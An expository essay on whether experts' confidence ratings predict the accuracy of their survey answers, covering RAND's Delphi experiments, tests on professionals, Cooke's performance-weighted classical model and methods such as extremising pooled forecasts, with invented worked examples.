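Readers of a survey about distant events can't wait for the outcomes to learn which answers to trust, but they can use respondents' ratings of their own confidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, whether an answer rated 5 deserves more credence than one rated 2 depends on whether both answers come from the same person or from different people.

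### Surer answers and surer people

Confidence is informative within a person if she is right more often on the questions where she feels surer. It is informative between people if those who are generally surer are right more often. Confidence can be informative in one way but not the other, as in this invented example of three experts who each answer 20 questions.

| Expert | Less sure answers | Surer answers | Average rating | Right overall |
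|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Rated 4: 6 of 10 right | Rated 5: 9 of 10 right | 4.5 | 15 of 20 |
| Ben | Rated 3: 6 of 10 right | Rated 4: 9 of 10 right | 3.5 | 15 of 20 |
| Clara | Rated 1: 6 of 10 right | Rated 2: 9 of 10 right | 1.5 | 15 of 20 |

All three are right 90% of the time when they feel surer and 60% when they feel less sure, so each person's ratings are a good guide to which of their own answers are more likely to be right. But Anna and Clara have the same score, and Anna's average rating is three times Clara's only because they use the scale differently.

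Suppose the survey's organiser keeps only the answers rated 4 or 5. Of those 30 answers, 24 (80%) are right. This is only slightly better than the 75% for all the answers, because she has kept Anna's ten shaky answers and thrown away Clara's ten good ones. If she had kept the surer half of each person's answers, 27 of the 30 (90%) would have been right.

Comparing an expert's confidence ratings with one another requires many answers from each person. If a survey asks each expert one main question, such as when machines will match human intelligence, there is no second rating to compare with the first. A high rating may then mean that the expert knows a lot about this question, or only that she gives high ratings to every question.

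### The RAND experiments

Some of the earliest tests of self-ratings come from the RAND Corporation, the American research institute that developed the Delphi method. In a Delphi exercise, people answer a questionnaire privately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. The group's answer is usually the median. *Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts* (Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg, 1964) describes an experiment that combined the Delphi method with a consensus computed from participants' ratings of their own competence.

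In 1968 Norman Dalkey and his colleagues at RAND ran a long series of experiments on the Delphi method. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports results from 14 groups of 11 to 30 people, mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). They estimated quantities found in an almanac, such as the number of telephones in use in Africa in 1965 or the number of women serving in the US Marines at the end of the Second World War. RAND chose questions whose answers the participants would not know but could estimate from other things they knew.

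In several of the experiments, the students also rated either their confidence in an answer or their competence on the question, usually from 1 to 5. Dalkey expected the students with the highest ratings to be more accurate as a subgroup than the whole group, but this did not happen in any of the experiments. The correlation between ratings and accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.65 across groups, which he called extremely variable.

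Chance could account for that much variation. If the true correlation between people's ratings and their accuracy were 0.4 everywhere, about one in nine groups of 15 people would show a correlation below 0.07, and about one in nine would show one above 0.65. Dalkey's figures are therefore as consistent with a steady, moderate correlation measured imprecisely in small groups as with one that differs from group to group.

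His test was also hard to pass, because a subgroup has fewer people whose errors can cancel out. Suppose a group has 16 members with independent errors, and the surer eight have a typical error of 1.0 and the other eight of 1.3. The average of all 16 answers has a typical error of √(8 × 1.0² + 8 × 1.3²)/16, or 0.29, while the average of the surer eight has a typical error of 1.0/√8, or 0.35. Dropping the less sure members therefore makes the group's answer worse, even though they are individually less accurate. Errors that everybody shares do not cancel out, so they reduce the advantage of a larger group, and Dalkey found that his groups shared a good deal of error.

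His favourable result was that the group's median answer tended to have a smaller error on questions where the group's average self-rating was higher. The claim that self-ratings "work" in Delphi studies rests on this result, which compares questions rather than people and so does not show that a confident member of the group is more accurate than a hesitant one.

The example of Anna, Ben and Clara helps to explain why the average rating can work even when individual ratings don't. The same people rate every question, so Anna's generous ratings and Clara's cautious ones shift every question's average by about the same amount. Differences between the averages therefore mostly reflect how familiar each question felt to the group.

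Averaging also removes a lot of random variation. When two groups rated the same 20 questions, their average ratings had a mean correlation of 0.81. If r is the typical correlation between two individuals' ratings, the correlation between the averages of two groups of n people is:

correlation between averages = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Many of the groups had about 15 members. With n = 15, a correlation of 0.81 between two groups' average ratings implies a correlation r of only about 0.22 between two individual students' ratings. Two students therefore agreed rather little on which questions they knew more about, even though the group averages agreed closely.

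Dalkey then combined the average rating with the spread of the answers. When the answers were close together and the average rating was 3 or more, the group's median was typically off by about 15%. With a moderate spread, it was off by a factor of 1.4 when the average rating was 3 or more, and by a factor of 1.9 when the rating was between 2.5 and 3. When the answers were widely scattered, the higher-rated questions had larger errors. Dalkey thought this might be because there were few questions in those categories.

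Soon afterwards, RAND's *The Delphi Method, III*, by Dalkey, Brown and Cochran, analysed whether self-ratings can be used to pick out more accurate subgroups. A later overview of Dalkey's research programme, *Group Judgment Technology*, is much more favourable to this method than his 1969 report. It lists selecting subgroups by self-rating among several changes that improved estimates much more than replacing face-to-face discussion with anonymous feedback. But it also describes the correlation between accuracy and self-rated competence on a given question as small, though statistically significant.

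The overview says that selection improved accuracy but not by how much, so it is weak evidence of the gain an organiser could expect. The gain might be compatible with the earlier failures if the later experiments chose a new subgroup for each question, since a student who knows about African telephones may know nothing about the Marines. A small correlation could also produce a useful gain if the groups were large enough to lose members without much harm.

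### From almanac questions to forecasts

Unlike a forecast, an almanac question has an answer that somebody already knows. In May 1969 Dalkey and Bernice Brown therefore asked 151 UCLA students to forecast demographic, economic and political events about one to six months ahead (Dalkey and Brown, 1971, *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*). The students worked in eight groups of about 20. Each group rated itself on 20 questions and answered them, then saw a summary of its answers and revised them. Of the experiment's 40 questions, 32 produced a usable outcome.

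The table gives the correlations for the first round of answers, alongside the earlier results from 16 groups that had answered almanac questions.

| Correlation between | Almanac questions | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average self-rating and group error | −0.46 | −0.60 |
| Spread of answers and group error | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Average self-rating and spread | −0.55 | −0.67 |
| Rating and spread together, and group error | 0.49 | 0.67 |

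The groups again made smaller errors on the questions where they rated themselves higher. Dalkey and Brown describe the correlations as significantly stronger for forecasts, but this is doubtful for the self-ratings. If each of the 32 forecasting questions counts as one observation, the true correlation behind the −0.60 could plausibly lie between about −0.3 and −0.8, a range that includes the almanac figure. It is safer to conclude that the average rating was not obviously a worse guide to accuracy for forecasts a few months ahead than for almanac questions.

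Groups rated themselves higher on questions where their members' answers agreed more (third row of the table). A rating therefore partly repeats what an organiser can already see in the spread of the answers. On almanac questions, the spread alone accounts for about 15% of the variation in error, and adding the ratings raises this to 24%. On forecasts, adding them raises the share only from 40% to 45%.

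How a group works may also affect how useful confidence is. Rowe and Wright (1996), in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques*, point to shortcomings in the research on whether techniques such as Delphi work, and want researchers to study the processes involved instead of comparing whole techniques. *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* describes four sales forecasting tasks in which established work groups made real forecasts using different techniques. The relationship between confidence and accuracy varied by technique. Adopting the forecast of the member the group judged most accurate gave one of the largest improvements over averaging the members' initial forecasts. Colleagues may have seen whose past forecasts came true, but survey organisers usually know much less about their respondents.

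### Tests on professionals

RAND's students were not specialists in telephones or marines, so they may have had little idea of how much they knew. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether professionals could judge their own knowledge better. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand in 2010, with 123 people working in fields such as medicine, epidemiology, veterinary science and ecology. Participants ranged from novices to experts with decades of experience.

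At each workshop, the participants briefly described their training and experience. Each person then privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well they expected themselves and the others to do on test questions about the subject. They answered five to ten factual questions using Speirs-Bridge and colleagues' four-step method. After discussing the answers as a group, they answered again in private. The researchers measured how far each person's best guesses were from the truth.

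People gave these ratings before seeing the questions, so the ratings measure self-rated expertise. The researchers also collected a confidence level for each range, but the paper doesn't compare those levels with accuracy.

People's ratings of themselves closely matched their peers' ratings of them, even where most participants did not know each other and had heard only about a minute of introduction from each person. Peer ratings also rose with years of experience, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84. People seem to have judged both themselves and others largely by their careers.

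The ratings were much more weakly related to accuracy. In the last two columns of the table, a positive figure means that experts with higher ratings were more accurate. The paper uses the opposite signs.

| Workshop | Experts | Questions | Self-rating and peer rating | Peer rating and accuracy, before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 10 | 0.68 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
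| Biosecurity | 24 | 10 | 0.68 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | 8 | 0.85 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 6 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

None of the twelve correlations with accuracy was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that status can't be used to identify the accurate members of a group, and that only testing people can find them. Every workshop had at least one person who was consistently fairly accurate. The average of a group's answers after discussion was usually about as accurate as the group's most highly regarded member, or more accurate.

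The workshops were too small to rule out a modest relationship. A correlation had to be about 0.40 to be significant in a workshop of 25 people, and about 0.55 in one of 13. Since nobody attended more than one workshop, the six results are independent and can reasonably be combined. The average correlation, weighted by workshop size, is 0.19 before discussion and 0.18 after it. These averages suggest that the more highly regarded experts were slightly more accurate, but both fall just short of significance.

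A short test also hides real differences in skill. Dalkey had found that his students' accuracy on ten odd-numbered questions correlated at about 0.4 to 0.6 with their accuracy on ten even-numbered ones. If the workshop scores were equally noisy, even a perfect measure of each expert's skill would correlate at only about 0.7 with scores on ten questions and about 0.6 with scores on five. The true correlation between reputation and skill could then be about 0.3 instead of 0.19. That would still be far too low to pick out the best expert in a room, but the results don't show that reputation and skill are unrelated.

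The accuracy figures are also for peer ratings. Self-ratings probably did equally badly, because they were so similar to peer ratings, with an overall correlation of 0.85. This does not strictly follow, however, since people may know about gaps in their own knowledge that their colleagues can't see. Peer ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with accuracy. Together, these two correlations mean that self-ratings could in principle have had any correlation with accuracy between about −0.36 and 0.68.

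Economists have tested confidence more directly. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts to forecast the outcome of 15 versions of an experiment in which online workers alternately pressed two keyboard keys for ten minutes, under different payments and other incentives. The experts' average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Forecasters with more citations, a higher academic rank or more experience of this kind of experiment were no more accurate than the others.

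DellaVigna and Pope found that forecasters' confidence predicted their accuracy to some extent, as did signs of effort and accuracy on other parts of the task. Using these measures together, they could identify unusually accurate people among the non-experts they had also recruited. Confidence was therefore more useful than the usual marks of academic status, at least when combined with the other two measures.

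In two tournaments run by the Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of social scientists, teams with scientific expertise in the subject they were forecasting did better than other teams. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023) compares the teams' monthly forecasts of matters such as political polarisation and life satisfaction with what happened. One tournament had 86 teams and the other had 120. On average, though, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of the general public.

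This result concerns a team's background, so it does not show that its members' confidence was justified, but it does suggest a reason why measures of expertise perform so differently. Research on the subject of the forecast is much closer to the knowledge the question requires than citations or seniority, which describe a whole career. Asking survey respondents whether they have worked on the particular problem may therefore be more informative than asking how expert they consider themselves.

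### When most people are wrong

In *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012), the Israeli psychologist Asher Koriat proposes that a person choosing between two answers calls to mind a few considerations from a large stock that most people share. She picks the answer that more of them support, and she feels confident if they nearly all agree. On this account, her confidence depends on that agreement rather than on whether her answer is correct.

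On this account, people feel most confident in the answers that most other people would also give. The most confident people will therefore usually be right when most people are right, but they will be the most likely to be wrong when the shared considerations are misleading.

Suppose 1,000 people are asked whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra. It is Canberra, but Sydney is bigger and more famous, so many of the considerations that come to mind favour the wrong city. If 70% of these considerations favour Sydney and each person thinks of three at random, the chance that all three favour Sydney is 0.7³, or 34.3%, and the chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. If people feel very sure when all three considerations agree and less sure when they split two to one, the answers will be as follows.

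| Confidence | People | Say Sydney | Say Canberra | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sure | 370 | 343 | 27 | 7% |
| Less sure | 630 | 441 | 189 | 30% |

People who are less sure are about four times as likely to be right as those who are more sure. An organiser who picked a respondent at random would have a 22% chance of being right, and one who trusted the confident answers would have a lower chance.

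Now suppose that 70% of the considerations favour the right answer, as they might for the capital of France. The numbers are the same, but the columns for right and wrong answers swap, so the very sure are right 93% of the time and the less sure 70%. The answers and ratings don't distinguish this question from the one about Australia, because in both cases 78% of people choose one answer and are surer of it than the minority are of theirs.

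In a survey with nine ordinary questions and one misleading one, 84% of the very sure answers and 66% of the less sure ones would be right, so confidence would still look useful overall. Readers could not tell from these averages that, on the misleading question, the very sure answers were right less often than the less sure ones.

In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012), Koriat tested whether the more confident person is more reliable by pairing participants who had worked separately. For each question, he took the more confident member's answer. This rule did better than the more accurate member of the pair on tasks where most people were right, but worse on tasks where most people were wrong. His experiments mainly concern choices between two answers, so they are less directly relevant to estimates of dates or costs.

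The RAND results fit his account fairly well, even though they concern quantities. Groups rated themselves higher on questions where their answers agreed, as one would expect if confidence follows consensus. Dalkey also found that students who kept their first answer after seeing the group's median had been more accurate to begin with than those who changed it. Most of the students who kept their answer were already close to the median, so they may have done so largely because they agreed with the group, rather than because their confidence was well founded.

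The Australia example also shows how people's confidence can indicate when they are more likely to be right without indicating who is more reliable. Everyone in the example has the same knowledge and the same stock of considerations, and they differ only in which considerations happen to come to mind. Over many questions of the ordinary kind, each person would be right more often when she felt surer, but in the long run nobody would be surer or more accurate than anyone else. This is an extreme case, since real experts differ in knowledge, but it may reasonably describe a panel of specialists with similar training who have read the same papers.

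### What a rating can tell a survey's organisers

Confidence ratings are most informative when each respondent rates many questions and most respondents know something useful about them. An organiser who asks 30 questions about technical milestones can compare each expert's ratings with that expert's own average, which removes the effect of some experts rating themselves more generously than others. The organiser can also average the ratings for each question to find where the panel is more confident. Dalkey's results suggest that the panel's answers to those questions will tend to be more accurate.

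The evidence gives much less support for using self-ratings to pick out the more reliable people. People who rate themselves higher may forecast somewhat better on average, but no study here found a relationship strong enough to justify trusting a particular respondent because she says she is very sure. A reputation that matches her self-rating doesn't justify it either. Burgman's experts and their peers agreed closely on who was expert, but neither could predict well who would be accurate.

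A high confidence rating also does little to protect against an error that a whole field shares. The AI researchers surveyed in 2022 mostly expected certain tasks to take years longer than they did. If their confidence followed the consensus, as Koriat's account implies, those with the most typical forecasts would have felt surest, and weighting the answers by confidence would have increased the error. Organisers most want the ratings to help with new questions, where nobody can tell in advance whether the typical view is right.

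Nearly all these tests used best guesses at quantities or choices between two answers, and a confidence rating has a clearer meaning for those than for a probability. *Group Judgment Technology* still lists using self-ratings to find the more knowledgeable people for probability judgements as a subject for future experiments. The RAND correlations are therefore weak evidence that an expert who gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and calls herself very confident is more reliable than one who gives the same figure hesitantly.

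## Should answers be weighted by confidence or by tested performance?

Suppose five experts estimate the chance of some event and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Expert | Estimate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 2 |
| B | 10% | 2 |
| C | 10% | 3 |
| D | 20% | 2 |
| E | 70% | 5 |

The median is 10% and the mean is 23%. To weight by confidence, the organiser multiplies each estimate by its rating, adds the results and divides by the sum of the ratings, which gives 450/14, or about 32%. Nearly all the change comes from E, whose share of the total weight rises from 20% to 36%. The other four estimates average about 11% with or without weighting.

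Whether 32% is better than 23% depends on why E ticked 5. She may have studied the question for a year while the others relied on general impressions, and then even 36% of the weight may be too little. Or she may tick 5 on every question. With only one rating per person, it is impossible to tell which. A weighted median, which puts half of the total weight on each side, would limit the error if E's confidence is misplaced. Here it falls midway between 10% and 20%.

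A simple formula gives the effect of weighting on any mean:

weighted mean − plain mean = r × s × v

Here r is the correlation between estimates and ratings, s is the standard deviation of the estimates, and v is the standard deviation of the ratings divided by their mean. For the five experts, r × s × v is 0.91 × 24 × 0.42, or about 9 points. Weighting therefore changes little unless the estimates and ratings both vary a lot and the surest people give unusually high or low answers.

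### The Clark Center's economists

The Clark Center for Global Markets, formerly the IGM Forum, weights the answers from its panels of economists by confidence. Members say how far they agree with a statement about policy and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The US panel has run since 2011 and had 41 members, according to the Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ*. The US and European panels together have over 80 members, according to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel*.

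The Clark Center's *Methodology* describes two graphs for each question. The unweighted graph shows percentages of the whole panel, including members who did not answer. The weighted graph leaves those members out and weights each response by its confidence rating divided by the total of all ratings.

The methodology does not report how much the weighting changes results, and comparing the two graphs would not show this, because only the weighted graph excludes panel members who did not reply. Suppose 20 members of a panel of 40 agree with a statement, 12 give other answers and eight do not reply. The unweighted graph shows 50% agreement, while the weighted graph shows 62.5% even if all 32 respondents are equally confident.

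The formula above suggests that weighting by confidence usually has a small effect. If 60% of respondents agree, s is 49 points. If their confidence ratings average 6 with a standard deviation of 1.8, v is 0.3. A correlation of 0.2 between agreeing and feeling sure would add about 3 points to the share who agree. If economists feel surer when they hold the usual view, as Koriat's account of confidence implies, the weighted graph will slightly exaggerate their consensus.

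### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method in the late 1980s that replaces self-ratings with a test. Analysts have used this "classical model" to study nuclear safety, food-borne disease, melting ice sheets and the volcano on Montserrat. Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, sets out the procedure:

1. **Seed questions.** The analysts write about ten questions from the experts' field whose answers they know or will soon know. One asked how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016. (The answer was 200.)
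2. **Ranges.** For each seed question and each question of real interest, the expert gives a middle value and limits that she thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below and a 5% chance of exceeding.
3. **Calibration score.** The analysts check how often the true values fell in each part of her ranges.
4. **Information score.** They measure how narrow her ranges are.
5. **Cut-off.** They give no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a certain level.
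6. **Weights.** They multiply each remaining expert's two scores and use the products as weights when averaging the experts' probability distributions.

The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Write pᵢ for these shares, sᵢ for the shares observed and N for the number of seed questions. The discrepancy is:

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

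The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, have a D at least as large as the one observed. The analysts estimate it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

The information score compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over a range that covers all the experts' answers. It does not depend on the true values, so anyone can get a high score by giving very narrow ranges. Doubling the score corresponds roughly to halving the width of a 90% range. The calibration score varies far more between experts, so it largely determines the weights.

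In this invented example, three experts answered ten seed questions. The second column shows how many true values fell below the lower limit, between the lower limit and the middle value, between the middle value and the upper limit, and above the upper limit.

| Expert | True values in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight without a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 84% |
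| Emil | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 15% |
| Fay | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | Under 1% |

Fay's ranges are about half as wide as Dora's, but they missed six of the ten true values, so she has almost no influence. In an ordinary survey, she might have rated her confidence highest of the three.

The cut-off is meant to keep experts honest, because with it an expert maximises her expected long-run score only by stating her real beliefs. The theory doesn't specify where to set the cut-off, so analysts usually choose the level at which the combined forecast scores best on the seed questions. That may exclude even good experts. A cut-off above 0.10 would leave only Dora. Cooke says that a zero weight is not a rejection, because the remaining experts already cover what the excluded ones contributed.

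One version of the model, called item weighting, calculates the information score separately for each question, so an expert gets more weight on questions where she gives a narrower range. This is a form of confidence weighting, but it applies only to experts who have passed a calibration test.

### Performance weights against equal weights

Most experts do badly on seed questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 studies conducted since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions from their own fields. Only 140 experts, about a quarter, had a calibration score of at least 0.05. If all had been well calibrated, about 95% should have reached that threshold. Most panels had one or two members who reached it.

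Researchers can compare performance weights with equal weights fairly only on questions that did not determine the weights. They can rarely use the questions of real interest, because nobody learns the answers in time. Cooke and colleagues therefore calculated weights from 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. They did this for every possible choice of 80%, which gives 45 combinations for a study with ten seed questions, and averaged the results.

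Performance weights had a higher combined score (calibration multiplied by information) in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur about once in five million tries. But equal weights had the better average calibration score, 0.54 against 0.43. (A perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5.) Performance weights did better overall because they produced much narrower ranges. These results therefore favour performance weights for a user who needs a precise answer, but not for one who cares only about calibration.

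For single best guesses, how the organiser combines the answers matters more than the weights. Cooke and colleagues started with the plain average of the experts' medians. Averaging the experts' whole distributions with equal weights, and then taking the median of the result, cut the typical error by about 32%. Adding item weights, which are based on performance, brought the reduction to about 39%. This extra gain may be somewhat overstated, because they set the weights and measured the error on the same seed questions.

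The beef question shows why this works. The average of 48 experts' middle values was 533, but the medians of both combined distributions were close to the true value of 200. A few very high guesses can pull up an average but have little effect on the median of a combined distribution. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) reports that expert point forecasts have so many extreme errors that averaging more forecasts may not bring the average closer to a stable number.

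Averaging the limits of experts' ranges is a worse mistake. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6. That range looks precise, but both experts think a value between 5 and 6 is very unlikely. Averaging their probability distributions instead keeps both original ranges as possibilities.

### Too few seeds, or the wrong ones

Ten seeds are few for judging an expert. Emil, the invented expert, scored 0.10 even though four of his ten ranges missed, which would happen to a calibrated expert only about 1.3% of the time. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, acknowledge that the approximation behind the score is not very good with few seeds. They think the score can detect only large differences between experts, but say such differences are usually present.

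Weights can also change greatly with the choice of seeds. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds, Cooke and colleagues calculated weights from every possible set of 13 seeds. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which three seeds were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

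Earlier tests had given conflicting results. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe a preliminary analysis by Robert Clemen in which performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, a result that could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40.

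These researchers removed one seed question at a time and predicted its answer using the others. Colson and Cooke object that this is biased against performance weights. If an expert did badly on the removed question, leaving it out improves her record, so she gets extra weight on the question she got wrong. In Colson and Cooke's own test, on 33 of the later 49 studies, performance weights did better in 26. Much of the favourable evidence therefore comes from the method's inventor and his collaborators, though they have published their data.

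A deeper objection is that the differences between experts might be luck. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each seed question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per study. Shuffling spreads the good answers of any consistently better experts among the others, but if the differences were luck, the real panels should score about the same as the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies.

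This is strong evidence that experts differ consistently within a set of seed questions, but it does not prove that the differences carry over to the target question. Experts who give ranges that are too narrow on the seeds will probably do the same on the target, because that habit does not depend much on the subject. Their knowledge may not carry over if the seeds concern last year's measurements and the target is a collapse that nobody has seen.

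Bolger and Rowe, in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), are the best-known critics of performance weighting. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, report that such critics argue stable differences between experts are too hard to measure. Bolger and Rowe also want experts tested on the target questions themselves. Hanea and colleagues share that concern, but argue that testing experts on seed questions, whose answers are already known, is better than not testing them at all.

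Good seed questions can reduce the problem. Cooke and colleagues advise analysts to describe a hypothetical experiment that would settle the target question, then look for similar experiments whose results are known but unpublished. This is harder for questions such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on near-term questions was unrelated to views on long-term risk, so next year's benchmark scores may be poor seeds, though they would be convenient.

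Testing experts on the probabilities of events takes far more seed questions than testing them on quantities. Hanea and Nane (2019), in *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions*, cite a rule of thumb for grouping probability forecasts into ten bands, centred on 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Each band should have at least four expected occurrences and four expected non-occurrences. The 5% band alone needs 80 questions, and all ten bands need 288.

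Hanea and Nane propose a calibration score that works with fewer questions. It compares the number of events that happened with the number that the expert's probabilities implied. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose an expert gives 95% to ten events, of which seven happen, and 5% to ten others, of which three happen. Her probabilities implied ten events and ten happened, so she gets a perfect score despite being badly overconfident. A better way to test respondents in an AI survey would be to include a few seed questions about quantities and ask for ranges.

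### Investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate

The classical model usually discourages discussion between experts, for fear that they will all make the same errors. The IDEA protocol, which Hanea and colleagues describe, combines tested performance with discussion. Its name stands for its four stages:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and answers privately, giving a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess.
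2. **Discuss.** The experts see one another's answers and, with a facilitator, compare evidence and clear up differences over what the question means.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert gives a second private answer.
4. **Aggregate.** The analysts combine the second answers, with equal or performance-based weights.

Unlike a traditional Delphi exercise, IDEA lets experts talk to each other directly. They don't have to agree, and they give their second answers privately, which protects them from pressure to follow a senior colleague.

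Hanea and colleagues used the protocol in the same IARPA tournament that produced Moore's results on calibration. Over four years, 150 people in groups of about ten answered at least some of 155 questions. In the later years, the researchers put the participants with the best Brier scores from the previous year into a "super-group" without telling them. The super-groups did better than the others, although the difference was not statistically significant in 2013–14, the year the researchers report in detail. Weighting one super-group's members by performance improved its score slightly further, but this improvement was not significant either. The researchers also calculated the weights from the same questions they used to test them.

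This is modest evidence that past performance predicts future performance. Part of the super-groups' advantage may also have come from discussing the questions with other good forecasters. Hanea and colleagues point out that the Good Judgment Project, the team that won the tournament, reached the same conclusion about past performance with far more people. By contrast, the width of IDEA participants' ranges was not a reliable guide to their accuracy.

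Discussion also seemed to help, since most participants who changed their answers moved towards the actual outcome. No comparison group answered twice without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from considering the question a second time.

### Other signs of skill

Building a record of past forecasts takes a lot of work, so organisers look for signs of skill that are easier to obtain. Credentials, experience and reputation are poor signs. Burgman's workshops suggested this, and *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022), a chapter on expert advice in conservation, concludes the same from several studies.

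People's behaviour during an exercise may be a better guide to their accuracy than what they say about themselves. Among IDEA participants who had answered at least 20 questions, those who commented more and shared or read more material had clearly better Brier scores. Keener people may already have been better forecasters, but an organiser who only wants to identify good forecasters doesn't need to know the cause. The Good Judgment Project found that its more accurate forecasters tended to do better on reasoning tests and to revise their forecasts more often. Any survey can include a short reasoning test, but organisers can observe revisions only if the same people answer repeatedly.

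Experts should be tested on the skill that the survey needs. Nane and Cooke found that experts with better calibration scores tended only weakly to give median estimates closer to the truth (a rank correlation of 0.25). An expert who gives well-calibrated ranges may therefore be a poor choice for a single best guess.

### Weights that need no outcomes

Before any outcome is known, organisers can test whether an expert's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose an expert gives a 30% chance that a treaty will collapse by 2030 and a 20% chance that it will collapse by 2040. Both can't be right, because any collapse by 2030 is also a collapse by 2040. The nearest consistent pair is 25% and 25%. Coherence weighting gives experts less weight the further their answers are from the nearest consistent set. Christopher Karvetski and colleagues published a method of this kind in 2013.

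Coherence is a useful check on care and understanding, but respondents can easily be coherent without knowing anything about the subject. An expert who answers 95% and 97% is coherent but may still be wrong about the treaty. A confusing question can also cause incoherence, as probably happened when the St. Louis weather forecasters gave rain probabilities for the whole city. Respondents can easily correct incoherent answers when the questions appear side by side, so the check works better when the questions are far apart.

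Dražen Prelec and his colleagues devised the "surprisingly popular" method for questions that most people get wrong. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The organiser then chooses the answer that is more common than people predicted.

Suppose again that 78% of people say Sydney is the capital of Australia and 22% say Canberra. Those who say Sydney think it is obvious, so they predict that 90% of people will agree. Those who say Canberra know that many people make this mistake, so they predict that 75% will say Sydney. The average prediction is 0.78 × 90% + 0.22 × 75%, or about 87% for Sydney and 13% for Canberra. Canberra's actual share of 22% is well above the predicted 13%, so the method picks Canberra, which is right.

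The method works here because the minority knows both the answer and the common mistake. It would lose that advantage if the minority had chosen Canberra only because different considerations happened to come to mind. Forecasts of distant events may be more like this, since nobody yet knows the answer. Asking experts to predict each other's answers would still reveal something about expert E, the confident dissenter. If she expects the others to average about 11%, she knows the usual view and has rejected it, but if she expects them to say 70% too, she may not know the arguments on the other side.

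### Pushing pooled forecasts towards 0 or 1

Even with good weights, an average of probabilities is often too cautious. Suppose five people all start at 50%, and each then sees a different, independent piece of evidence that raises her estimate to 70%. The average is 70%, but someone who had seen all five pieces should estimate 98.6%, because each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, giving combined odds of (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If all five people had seen the same piece of evidence, 70% would be correct.

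Analysts therefore often "extremise" a pooled forecast by moving it towards 0 or 1. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, describe a common formula for turning a probability p into a new one:

new p = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

If γ is greater than 1, the forecast moves away from 50%. The right value of γ is 5 in the example with independent evidence and 1 in the example with shared evidence. Random error is another reason to extremise. When the right answer is close to 0% or 100%, there is more room to err towards the middle than towards the end, so errors pull the average towards 50%.

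Han and Budescu cite an analysis of more than 2,000 forecasters in the IARPA tournament in which extremising improved pooled forecasts. Groups of experts needed less extremising than groups of non-experts, presumably because experts share more of their information, and medians needed less than means. Some forecasts should instead be made less extreme. Han and Budescu calculated, with hindsight, the best γ for each forecast that individual economists had given the European Central Bank. The median was 0.91 for inflation and 0.73 for unemployment. Both are below 1, which means most of those forecasts had been too extreme.

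Extremising can change a survey's result more than any choice of weights. Setting γ to 2 changes the five experts' median from 10% to 1.2%. If their question never resolves, nobody can check whether 2 was the right value.

The formula also assumes a starting probability of 50%, which is wrong for rare events. Suppose an event has a background chance of 1%, and two experts with independent evidence both put it at 10%. Each expert's evidence has multiplied the odds by 11, so together they imply a probability of about 55%. The formula with γ at 2 would again give 1.2%, lowering the forecast when it should rise.

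## What do people report when they have not thought about a question?

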